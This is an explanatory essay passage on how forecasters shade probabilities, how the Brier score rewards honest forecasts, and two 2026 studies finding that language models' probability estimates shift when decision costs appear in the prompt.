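Decision-makers could correct for a forecaster's shading if they knew its size, but forecasters who shade their numbers rarely say so. Readers who discount every forecast as a precaution will misjudge the honest ones. It is hard to tell how many AI forecasters shade their numbers, because most of their long-range questions have no answers yet. A forecaster who wants people to act on a high number may also have good reasons for it, so the motive alone doesn't show that the number was shaded.

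One remedy is to reward accuracy with a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the real probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by publishing the probability they believe. Someone who believes 5% and publishes 32% adds about 0.07 to it. This works for forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, which can be checked within a year or two. It does little for forecasts of extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to be penalized if extinction happened.

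The costs of error are still a good reason for a forecaster to study a question sooner, gather more data or ask a second person to check the result.

### Language models asked for a probability

People increasingly ask language models to make such judgements, and two experiments from 2026 tested whether the models keep probabilities separate from costs. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) used four AI systems that review patches, which are proposed changes to software. For each of 360 problems, they collected one patch that passed an automated test and one that failed. Each system estimated the probability that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it.

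One version of the prompt treated the two errors as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The patch and the evidence were identical in both, so the probability should have stayed the same, but it changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the system.

Much of that was ordinary variation, because the systems also gave different answers when they received the same prompt twice. Changing the costs added 2.0 to 6.8 points to this variation. The effect was clear in three of the four systems but had no consistent direction. The systems may have copied some of the numbers from the prompt. When a second model had found no problem with a patch, one system answered exactly 9.1% in 37 of 80 cases, and it never gave that answer when the prompt didn't contain the figure.

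The shifts led to bad decisions. Under the ten-to-one costs, the systems lost between 1.4 and 3.7 per problem because they accepted too many bad patches. Rejecting both patches would have meant a loss of 1. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same 9.1% threshold to the probabilities that the systems had given under equal costs, the loss fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. The distorted probabilities had therefore made the decisions worse, but using the equal-cost probabilities was still no better than rejecting every patch, so it isn't a useful way to approve patches.

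Three of the four systems chose the action that their own stated probability implied in 88% to 98% of cases. Smaller models often fail to do this. Yamin and colleagues tested six of them on 200 descriptions of real cases, combining each case with five pairs of costs and eight ways of wording the decision. They ran each combination twice, which made 16,000 prompts.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning cut that share to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. But reasoning did not reliably stop the probabilities from changing when the costs were stated. After allowing for random variation, they shifted by 16 to 24 points when the models answered directly and by 10 to 27 points when the models reasoned or saw a worked example first.

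Training helped with both problems. Models that practised keeping their first estimate and applying the threshold to it shifted their probabilities by only 2 to 12 points when they answered directly. They still chose wrongly in 16% to 43% of cases when the decision came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy. Before training, models answering directly correctly identified which cost a prompt had left out, or that none was missing, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%.

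Yamin and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model could pass their test with a badly wrong probability. Someone who wants a chatbot to estimate how likely AI is to take their job would be safest asking before they mention what they stand to lose, then comparing the answer with the threshold themselves. It would be difficult to correct the estimate afterwards, because the costs raised some models' estimates and lowered others'.
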